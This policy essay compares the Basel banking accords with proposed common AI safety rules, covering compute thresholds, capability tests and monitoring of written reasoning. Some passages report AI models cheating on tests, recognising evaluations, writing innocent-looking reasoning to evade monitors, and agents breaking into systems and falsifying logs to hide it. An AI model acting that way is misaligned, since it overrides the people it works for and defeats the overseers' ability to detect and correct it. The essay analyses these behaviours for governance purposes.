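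The low charge for mortgages was partly political, because influential members wanted to protect their policies on home ownership. But it was also reasonable in the 1980s, when mortgages went to people with good credit. The rule had become a mistake by the mid-2000s, because American lenders were also offering subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave securities containing these loans the same high grades as before, so a bank could earn more from the riskier securities without holding any more capital.

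### How banks in many countries came to hold similar assets

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how banks could avoid even more of the requirement by setting up a conduit, a separate company that bought long-term assets with short-term loans. A conduit typically bought assets that took three to five years to pay off. It financed them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually came due within 30 days, and repaid the old debt by selling more. The bank guaranteed the debt and so carried most of the risk, but regulators in most countries treated the usual kind of guarantee as if it carried little. From 2004, American banks needed 90% less capital for assets in a conduit than for the same assets on their own books. British and German banks needed none until they began to adopt Basel II, the second version of the accord, in 2006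 and 2007.

Romano takes her figures on foreign banks from *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010). In January 2007, conduits had about $1.2 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, and nearly half of their sponsors were financial institutions from outside the United States. Commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of paper issued in dollars, and foreign banks sponsored $412 billion (58%) of that.

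These figures measure how much the conduits had borrowed, not how many American mortgages they held. Conduits also bought car loans, credit card debts and companies' unpaid invoices, and there is no complete record of which countries the assets came from. But eight of the ten largest conduits for which Acharya and Schnabl found this information held more assets from America than from any other country.

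One of the ten was Ormond Quay, which belonged to Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank. In July 2007 it held $11.4 billion of securities, all with the top credit rating. More than half were based on home loans, and 38% came from the United States. Ormond Quay had about $36 million of equity to absorb losses, or 0.3% of its assets.

### The crisis of 2007–2009

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage assets. Investors then refused to renew their loans to conduits, and by December the outstanding commercial paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Banks had to honour their guarantees. The German banks Sachsen Landesbank and IKB had guaranteed more than three times their equity capital and couldn't pay, so they were among the first banks to collapse. Outside investors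 got nearly all of their money back. Assuming that conduit assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion on them.

Romano argues that common rules also made the panic worse. Regulators had required or encouraged banks to manage risk with similar statistical models, which led many banks to sell similar assets at the same time. The sales drove prices down further, and accounting rules then forced banks that hadn't sold anything to record losses too. Banks stopped lending to each other because they couldn't tell which ones were in trouble.

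Similarity among banks can be dangerous even if each bank looks safe by itself. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, point out that similar banks tend to get into trouble at the same time, when none of them is strong enough to withstand another's failure. They compare this with the stock market crash of 1987, when many large investors followed strategies that required them to sell after prices fell. By selling together, these investors turned a small shock into a 30% crash. Goodhart and Wagner think regulators add to the problem by promoting "best practice" in risk management, which in the extreme would lead every bank to use the same system and react the same way.

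AI regulators could make a similar mistake by telling every developer to rely on the same safety test, even if it was the best one available. But not every common rule has this effect. Romano notes that a simple limit on bank borrowing that treated all assets alike would not have steered banks towards mortgages.

### How slowly the committee revised its rules

Critics found many flaws in the 1988 accord. *Faulty Basel* (Levinson, 2010) recounts that the committee spent the 1990s trying to fix them, began work on a replacement, Basel II, in 1998 and approved it in 2004. The United States was still moving to Basel II when the crisis began. The committee works by consensus, and its membership had grown from 12 in the 1970s to 27 by 2010.

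The new version kept the preference for mortgages, and regulators had little sign that this was a problem. From 1998 to 2006, subprime borrowers mostly repaid or refinanced their loans because house prices were rising. In May 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke still expected the subprime trouble to have a limited effect on the wider economy. Romano suggests that regulators may have been even less inclined to reconsider the international standard because they knew how hard it would be to change.

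The committee raised capital requirements after the crisis but kept the system of risk weights and the lower weight for mortgages. Levinson adds that national governments had put off important reforms of their own while waiting for international agreements.

### Was the common rule to blame?

The crisis had other causes, many of which Romano acknowledges. American politicians of both parties wanted more people on low incomes to own homes. Specialised non-bank lenders made many of the mortgages. The Federal Reserve preferred to clean up after a bubble rather than try to burst it. Some of the biggest American failures, including Lehman Brothers, were investment banks, not commercial ones.

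Banks might have bought the same assets even without a common rule. Goodhart and Wagner note that governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and that managers are less likely to lose their jobs if their rivals did just as badly. Romano replies that Basel made it easier for banks to imitate each other by marking out which assets to buy. As evidence, she points out that banks held more mortgage-backed securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did. That fits her argument, but some banks also held these securities because they had assembled them and not yet sold them.

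Another theory blames countries such as China and Germany that earned more abroad than they spent there and put the savings into American assets. If so, banks in those countries should have been fairly safe. But Acharya and Schnabl found that a country's use of conduits was unrelated to whether it ran a surplus, and that German bank shares did worst of all. They blame weak regulation, but call this a conjecture based on comparing a few countries' rules.

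Their comparison both supports and weakens Romano's case. In the early 2000s, Spain's regulator required banks to hold the full 8% capital against assets in conduits, reportedly because it was worried about a housing boom. Portugal may have followed Spain's lead. No bank in either country sponsored a conduit, except Santander, which did so through a British subsidiary. Canada wrote its own variant in 2004, which required no capital for guarantees that paid out only in a general market disruption. When the crisis came, some Canadian banks argued that it wasn't a general market disruption and refused to pay, so the conduits they had guaranteed defaulted on investors such as Canadian money market funds.

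Spain avoided one danger by having a different rule. Canada made its own mistake, which seems to have hurt mostly Canadians. Both cases support diversity, but they also show that Basel was a minimum that governments were free to exceed. If Britain and Germany could have set the same capital charge as Spain, the common rule wasn't the only cause of their losses. Spain's example also didn't help others notice the mistake in time. Until August 2007, its strict rule would have looked like an expense with no benefit.

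Levinson also uses Spain to argue for diversity. It was the only large economy that made its banks set aside extra reserves during the boom, and its biggest banks came through the crisis better than most in Europe. The rule helped, but not enough to protect the whole system. In 2012, two years after Levinson wrote, Spain needed European loans to rescue several of its savings banks.

The American rules are a more serious problem for Romano's argument. American banks got the low capital charge for highly rated securities from a separate US rule, not from Basel II. In 2004 American regulators also chose to keep most of the advantage for conduits, and they could have required more capital for subprime securities without asking any other country. British and German banks adopted Basel II too late for its low charge to explain much of what they bought during the boom, and the treatment of conduits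 probably mattered more.

Basel seems to have helped spread the error by giving many governments the same weak starting point, but most of them then chose to stay there. In a lecture described in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, Romano said only that "maybe" the crisis would have remained largely American, which is impossible to test.

Without the accords, governments might also have competed to weaken their rules. Levinson writes that after Mexico defaulted on its debts in the early 1980s, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because their regulators required so little capital, so Congress asked for a common international standard.

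Levinson credits financial cooperation with gains, including banks that hold more capital than they did in the 1970s. But he sees little evidence of races to the bottom in finance, because big customers care how well a bank is regulated and the largest banks have stayed in London and New York. His own history makes this less convincing, because the complaint about Japan influenced Congress without any large bank having to leave the United States.

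### Why a common rule may be weak from the start

An international rule can also be mistaken because governments knowingly agreed to something weaker than most of them wanted. Suppose Arden wants an audit of frontier models to last twelve weeks, Brill won't accept more than two, and a third country wants six. If all three must consent, the audit will last two weeks. If a majority can decide, it will probably last six.

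Powerful countries can improve on this by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Britain and the United States agreed on their own capital standard in 1986. Japan joined them because it feared that a British-American plan would harm its banks, and the rest of the Basel Committee then joined too. Even so, the final standard was weaker than the one Britain and the United States had first agreed on.

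Members also bargained over what counted as capital. Romano lists three doubtful items in the definition, each important to some members' banks: deferred tax assets for Japan, rights to collect mortgage payments for the United States, and minority stakes in other financial companies for France and Germany. When the committee tightened the definition after the crisis, it kept all three and limited each to the same percentage. A similar bargain over AI might exempt the type of model that each leading country's developers specialise in.

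Setting a minimum requirement too low does less damage than setting a maximum too low, because Arden can still exceed a minimum and require twelve weeks. But it may hesitate if its developers complain that everyone else requires two.

### One rulemaker to influence

A single rulemaker is also a more valuable target for companies that want weak rules. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from a weaker rule in each of ten countries, and that a lobbying campaign has a 30% chance of success. A campaign is worth up to 3 if it targets one country's rule and up to 30 if it targets a common rule for all ten. The developer would therefore pay for campaigns against the common rule that would be too expensive to run against one country's rule.

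In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, about industry influence on policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In 15 of 17 interviews, experts described companies shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. In 13, they named direct advocacy such as lobbying. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out new competitors.

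Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered Mistral. An exemption in that act applies in all 27 member states, so he had only one law to influence.

Still, these interviews don't show that companies find a single rulemaker easier to influence. Wei and colleagues say industry influence could lead to a poor federal law that overrides state laws, but it could also lead to a lack of uniform rules, with gaps that companies can exploit. None of the experts interviewed thought companies were trying to change who makes the rules at the time. They might answer differently now that trade groups are asking Congress for a national AI law.

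A single rulemaker also attracts more attention from journalists and campaigners, and it can afford more experts than a small country can. If a harm crosses borders, separate rules are more vulnerable to lobbying than a single rule, because a developer may need to persuade only one of ten governments to have somewhere to build a dangerous model.

### Better rules and copied mistakes

Governments that pool their expertise can write a better rule than any of them would alone. This matters for AI because many countries have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. But the rule has to be much better to make up for lock-in. In the example at the start of this section, mistakes in the common rule last four times as long, so pooling would have to reduce the chance of a mistake from 30% to 7.5% to keep the total harm the same. Expertise also helps less if the experts share a blind spot. The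 Basel Committee could draw on specialists from the world's leading central banks and still misjudged the risk of mortgages.

Governments that keep separate rules can still make the same mistake. Levinson says that supervisors in many emerging economies treated Basel II as the standard to aspire to because they wanted to prove they could oversee banks as well as rich countries do. Governments could copy a flawed AI audit from Arden for the same reason. But a government that copied a rule can drop it without asking anyone, so copying can spread an error without locking governments into it as harmonization can.

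Different rules also don't guarantee that companies behave differently, since banks have their own reasons to imitate each other. Goodhart and Wagner would require banks to hold more capital if their profits or share prices moved closely with the rest of the industry. Even if every country adopted that rule, it would reward banks for being different. Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes keeping the Basel framework but letting countries depart from it with other members' approval.

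Lock-in can also protect a good rule. If every government must agree to a change, a single government can stop the others from weakening a strict standard. This protection matters more as people forget the disaster that led to the rule. In GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel*, Michael Hsu, then the acting head of an American banking agency, warned that fading memories of the 2008 financial crisis were making countries more likely to compete over bank regulation again.

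But the protection depends on governments' willingness to follow the rule. In late 2025, every member of the Basel Committee, including the Americans, backed a call to apply the latest accord "in full and consistently", according to BasisPoint Insight's *The Basel Consensus Is Cracking*. At the same time, Davies (2025) described an increasingly obvious American break from the accord in *Basel consensus, reforms under pressure by US banks*. The committee has no power to enforce its rules, so a country can stop applying them without persuading the other members to change them.

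## Which AI safety practices could be written into rules too early?

A safety practice is ready for a common rule if it will probably stay useful for longer than it takes governments to amend the rule. Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents meet that standard. Specific compute thresholds, specific capability tests and reading a model's written reasoning don't, because each can lose much of its value within a year or two. An outdated rule can also do harm, because people may keep treating a model that satisfies it as safe.

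### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*. California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. Utah's failed bill did too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's legislators at first also required computing costs above $100 million, but dropped that condition to match California's definition.

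Legislators have good reasons to set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, and an outsider can check that figure more easily than a claim about what the model can do.

But a threshold can become too low as chips get cheaper and more developers cross it, including some well behind the frontier. It can also become too high, because better training methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

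Training methods can improve very quickly. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of data, then refine it in post-training. Until recently, for most language models, developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training techniques for "reasoning" models that let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs only $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

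Suppose the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold. If training then became ten times more efficient, a developer could produce the same ability with 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. After a second tenfold gain, the model would fall below both. If every jurisdiction had set its threshold at 10^26, the first gain would have put the model below all of them.

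Something like this may already have happened with ordinary capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI also estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the trend, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4. If these rough figures are right, most of the best models of that period fell below the American threshold, but many probably exceeded the European one.

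The problem may be temporary for the largest developers, because their leading models may well exceed 10^26 operations of training compute from now on. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers were increasing post-training so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. Bengio and colleagues report that larger initial training runs still improve models.

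Rules written for today's frontier models may not cover the models that later catch up with them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

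The operations are also hard to count. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the computing that went into the larger one. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, includes the generation of synthetic data in the total. The three state laws count the original training run and later modifications but don't mention synthetic data, so they might not cover a small model trained on data from a very large one. None of these laws counts the computing a model uses to answer questions, although Bengio and colleagues report that increasing it has brought particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks.

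Legislators knew that their numbers would age, and each text contains some way to revise them.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change the number | Scheduled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission | None fixed; the Commission must act "when necessary" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, on advice from a state agency | Yearly, the first by January 2027 |
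| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature, on advice from a state office | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | The legislature, on advice from a state agency | Yearly, the first by January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (pending; text of July 2026) | 10^26 | A federal regulator, but only upwards | At least every two years |

The American reviews are slow compared with the technology. GPT-5 came out about eleven months after researchers developed the techniques that made it cheaper to train. California's agency has fifteen months from the signing of SB 53 to make its first recommendation, and the legislature must then pass a new law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the first recommendation there could take two and a half years. The final RAISE Act, contained in the New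 York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets a state office write rules to implement the law. That power doesn't mention the threshold, so changing it probably requires a new law there too.

California could have had a faster way to update its rules. Proposed amendments to SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let an agency update the definition of a covered model itself starting in 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

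The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. The regulator would have to take better algorithms into account, even though they are usually a reason to lower the threshold.

The EU's rule should age better because it depends less on a compute threshold. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its developer used less than 10^25 operations to train it. The American state laws have no such provision, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations falls outside their definition of a frontier model, however dangerous it is.

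### Capability tests

A rule could regulate models by what they can do rather than by computing power, but then someone has to choose the tests. If legislators name a test in the law, they fix what it covers, how hard it is and how to score it.

The research organisation METR runs one of the best-known tests of how much AI systems can do on their own. It gives a model tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model from early 2025, at about an hour. By May 2026, one model had already reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

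Suppose Arden had passed a law in early 2025 that required a licence for any model able to do 20-hour tasks. The best models then managed about an hour, so the limit would have seemed remote. A little over a year later, officials would have had no reliable way to tell which models had crossed it. They could have demanded licences based on a doubtful estimate, or allowed the models without licences until someone built a test with longer tasks.

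A rule based on test scores would also have to specify how to count cheating. METR's result for one OpenAI model in June 2026 depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The choice could also determine whether a law applies. In an invented test of 100 tasks, a model completes 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35, and the law restricts any model that completes at least half. If the regulator counts cheating as failure, the model scores 45% and the law doesn't restrict it. The model scores 65% if cheating counts as success and 56% (45 of 80) if those 20 tasks are left out, so the law restricts it in both cases. Each method has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't shown the skill that the test measures, but it may be more dangerous than one that fails honestly.

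A test can also become unreliable because models have seen the answers. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks that developers had used to compare their models, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes them look more capable than they are. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which makes models look less capable. A regulator that relied on the benchmark could therefore have overestimated or underestimated a model's abilities.

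OpenAI also builds models that those benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. Its reasons for withdrawing support may be sound, but a developer shouldn't be able to retire a legally required test on its own. But if a statute specifies the test, the regulator has to keep using it until legislators change the law, even if everyone agrees it no longer works.

Writing a test into many countries' laws would probably make it unreliable sooner, because developers gain more from training for a test that decides whether they can sell everywhere than for one that matters in a single market. According to Bengio and colleagues, models also now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

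None of the three state laws names a test. Legislators elsewhere could follow their example by giving a regulator the power to choose several tests, keep some of them secret and replace them without a new law. Governments could still agree on how to report a result, including how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and how the tester scored cheating. Those details would remain useful after the test was out of date.

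### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers can check these steps, or have another model check them, for signs of a plan to cheat or deceive users. This safety check is attractive because it may reveal a bad intention before the model acts on it.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the written steps reflect what the model is doing. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning and still do something harmful, or write so little that a monitor learns nothing. Researchers call how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning *monitorability*. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026.

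A developer can't assume that a check that worked on one model will work as well on the next. If Arden had required developers to read a model's written reasoning before releasing it, they could comply with each new model while learning less and less from the check. The rule could even make the check less useful. If Arden blocked models whose reasoning looked suspicious, developers would have a reason to train models to write reasoning that looks more innocent, which might remove the warning signs without changing the behaviour.

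Acting early could also protect a safety practice from competitive pressure. A developer may find that a model works faster or better if its reasoning is shorter or harder for people to follow. Developers that keep their models' reasoning readable could then lose ground to rivals, and all of them might give up readability even though each would prefer to keep it. A common rule could prevent this, but only if legislators wrote it before the practice disappeared.

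A duty to measure monitorability and publish the result would probably stay useful for longer than a duty to rely on written reasoning. Regulators could see when the check was getting weaker, and developers would have less reason to make reasoning look innocent. Legislators should still let a regulator choose how to measure monitorability, for the same reasons as with other tests.

Existing laws mostly avoid this problem by regulating the danger without prescribing a method for addressing it. California, New York and Illinois require a developer to report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The duty applies whether the developer discovers the deception from the model's reasoning or in some other way, but a developer that can no longer detect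 deception will have nothing to report.

### Developers' safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework is easier to put into law, because the developer has already written it. Under SB 53, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects an unreleased model from theft. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

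California enforces whatever a developer currently promises. The developer may change its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A rule that had fixed the older text would have kept this stricter commitment in force after the company no longer wanted it. This differs from the risk with compute thresholds and tests, where a rule could preserve a practice that no longer works.

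That doesn't mean governments should make the frameworks permanent law. Developers will make fewer promises if they expect every one to become permanent. The law would also preserve a framework's mistakes, such as a test that no longer measures anything. A law that held only Anthropic to a pause would leave its rivals free to carry on. If a pause is worth requiring, legislators should require it of every developer in the same position rather than depend on one company to volunteer.

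Lawmakers could still make promises harder to withdraw. California's 30-day rule lets a developer adopt a weaker framework before telling the public. A law could instead require the developer to announce the change some months in advance and keep the old promise until then. The developer could still replace a test that wasn't working, and regulators would have time to respond if it was dropping a safeguard.

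### Fixing goals and leaving methods open

Supporters of early rules can reply that none of this is a reason to wait, because a law can set the goal and leave the method open. A duty to prevent a model from helping amateurs build weapons still applies when a test becomes outdated. Developers can switch to a better method without asking permission, and countries can share the goal while their developers try different ways to meet it.

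The state laws largely take this approach. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The New York text requires slightly more, since developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same subjects, while in California they need only describe how they "approach" them.

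The drawback is that a developer can largely define safety for itself. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that scores above 40 on a named test of biological knowledge, while another promises to take "appropriate measures" against biological risks. If both release a model that scores 45, the first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. The second has probably done nothing a court would punish, although its model is just as dangerous. A law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum standard for them gives developers a reason to make vague ones.

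The people who must enforce or obey vague duties also complain about them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended the act to align it with California's, which states more clearly what developers must publish but lets them set the safety standard themselves.

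Illinois tried to strengthen this approach with independent audits and met a similar objection. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in the bill that would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators added qualifications for auditors and more detail on what an audit should cover. A representative of the trade group TechNet still complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

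The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to check whether a developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. It doesn't require them to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with a weak plan could pass the audit by following it. The audit must also meet "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has few accepted methods for an auditor to apply.

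A law that fixes a test method is easier to enforce than one that only sets a goal. An inspector can tell whether a model scored above 40, but that score may mean little two years later. The most workable compromise is probably to put the goal in the statute and let a regulator set and update minimum methods. The regulator needs enough expertise to judge developers' choices and enough independence to resist their lobbying. Without both, an open-ended law is likely to leave the decisions with developers.

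### Which practices are settled enough for a common rule

Governments could already agree to require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish their risk assessments when they release a model, report serious incidents, and let outsiders check their compliance. These duties don't depend on any one test or training method, and they help governments find out which safety measures work best.

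A common rule can use a compute threshold as a first filter if regulators can raise or lower it and can also cover dangerous models that fall below it. Governments should agree on how to count operations before they agree on the threshold. They shouldn't write a particular capability test into a treaty or statute, or accept a model's readable reasoning as proof that it is safe.

Even the settled duties need definitions that someone can correct. Incident reporting is perhaps the least controversial duty, but California, New York and Illinois share a definition with a serious gap. Its categories for stolen frontier model weights and loss of control of a model cover only events that cause death or bodily injury. A theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone would usually go unreported, although that is when a warning would help most. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition. California's legislators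 also used a broader definition in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where a theft of weights counts if it damages property.

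## Which AI risks need a common rule, and which can bear different ones?

A common rule matters most for risks where one careless country could cause a disaster for everyone, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Countries can safely have different rules where most of the harm stays within their own borders, as with biased hiring tools. Different rules are an advantage when countries are looking for something that only one of them has to find, such as a better safety test.

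The distinction comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, and he described two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount. If each family on an island maintains the sea wall beside its own land, for example, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

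The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could return from any country where it survived. The polio vaccines were a best-shot success, since American researchers developed them and the whole world used them. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, no matter which country makes them.

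In Hirshleifer's theory, people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. A family that neglects its stretch of wall floods its own house, but a laboratory can hope that another will find the vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this prediction.

Barrett is less hopeful about governments. He classifies defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, but expects countries to spend too little on prevention. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and can't rely on the others, so it prefers to stockpile vaccines for itself. Even smallpox eradication nearly failed, although it cost only about $100 million and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Some poor countries couldn't eliminate the disease without help.

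A country could be the weakest link in AI for the same reason, if it had nobody who could inspect a frontier model. In that case, money and training would help more than threats. Money and training would help much less if the country kept its rules weak on purpose to attract developers whose models mostly harm people abroad.

### Five jurisdictions and a faulty rule

Suppose five jurisdictions each write a safety rule for frontier models, and each rule independently has a 0.2 chance of being faulty. If they share one rule instead, that rule has the same chance of being faulty, but any fault would affect all five jurisdictions.

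If one faulty rule anywhere is enough to cause a disaster, five separate rules prevent it only if all of them are sound. The chance of that is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the chance of disaster is about 0.67. With a common rule, the chance of disaster is 0.2.

If one sound rule anywhere is enough to prevent the disaster, five separate rules fail only when all of them are faulty. The chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.2 for the common rule.

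Many risks lie somewhere between these extremes:

| Faulty rules needed for a disaster | Chance with separate rules | Chance with a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Two | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Four | 0.007 | 0.2 |
| All five | 0.0003 | 0.2 |

The common rule is much safer than separate rules if one faulty rule is enough to cause a disaster, and slightly safer if it takes two. If it takes three or more, separate rules are much safer.

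If a faulty rule only harms people in its own jurisdiction, the expected number of failures is one under separate rules or a common one, but the spread differs. Separate rules lead to two failures or fewer 94% of the time, while a common rule leads to none or five. Failures that happen together can do more damage, as the Basel example showed. For harms that add up across borders, the expected total is also equal if each failure does the same damage, but separate rules are safer if the world can cope with two failures and not with three.

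### More realistic assumptions

Real governments copy each other, so their mistakes are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five jurisdictions copy the same rule without any agreement, and a 50% chance that they write their rules independently. If one faulty rule is enough to cause disaster, the possibility of copying lowers the chance of disaster from 0.67 to 0.44. If one sound rule is enough to prevent disaster, which is where diversity should help most, it raises the chance from 0.0003 to 0.1, a more than 300-fold increase.

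Few jurisdictions host frontier developers, which reduces the danger from separate rules. If only two of the five could produce a dangerous model, and one faulty rule between them were enough for a disaster, the chance of disaster would be 0.36 instead of 0.67. If only one could, separate rules would be no more dangerous than a common one. But the number of jurisdictions that could produce such a model grows as training gets cheaper and other developers catch up.

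A common rule may also be better or worse than the average national rule. In the weakest-link case, it could be three times as likely to be faulty as each national rule and still be safer overall. In the best-shot case, it would be safer only if its chance of failure were below 0.0003, which no committee could guarantee.

Separate rules may also be faulty because governments deliberately weaken them to compete for developers. If this competition raised each jurisdiction's chance of a faulty rule to 0.4, the chance of disaster would rise to 0.92 for a weakest-link risk but would still be only 0.01 for a best-shot risk.

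However, these figures leave out how long a mistake lasts. In the earlier example of lock-in, governments took three years to find and correct a mistake in a separate rule, and twelve years to do so in a common one. With those durations and five jurisdictions, separate rules would expose the world to a weakest-link risk for about 2.0 years on average (0.67 × 3), and a common rule for 2.4 years (0.2 × 12). Slow amendment would cancel the common rule's advantage, even for the kind of risk where the case for it is strongest.

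A floor avoids much of this problem. Suppose the five jurisdictions agree on a minimum and also write their own rules on top of it, and that one sound layer is enough to protect a jurisdiction. A disaster then requires a faulty floor and at least one faulty rule on top, and the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13. If governments correct their own rules after three years, the average exposure is only 0.4 years. But governments may not bother to write a second rule once they have agreed on the first, or the two layers may have the same flaw. In either case, the floor would be little better than any other common rule.

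### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it don't control and can't easily stop. If one such system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer able to build it. A common minimum standard for testing and containing these systems would then be very valuable.

Nobody knows whether one system could do that much damage, so this may not be a weakest-link case. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Containment failed badly at one developer without causing a global catastrophe. A more capable system might be harder to stop. If other countries could still contain it, the risk would belong in one of the middle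 rows of the table, where having different defences helps.

Harm from an AI system can reach countries that have no say over its developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. VOA reports that Australia later described this as a breach of a government health data portal. Because OpenAI is an American company, it is mainly up to the United States to regulate how it tests and contains its agents. Australia could make good containment a condition of selling AI there, but an agent can reach Australian websites without being on sale in Australia. The breach was far from a catastrophe, but it shows why Australians have an interest in American safety rules.

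### Help with biological weapons

A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen comes closest to posing a pure weakest-link risk. The amateur can choose whichever model refuses least, and the disease can spread to countries that regulated their own models well. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards protect little if another developer offers the same ability without them.

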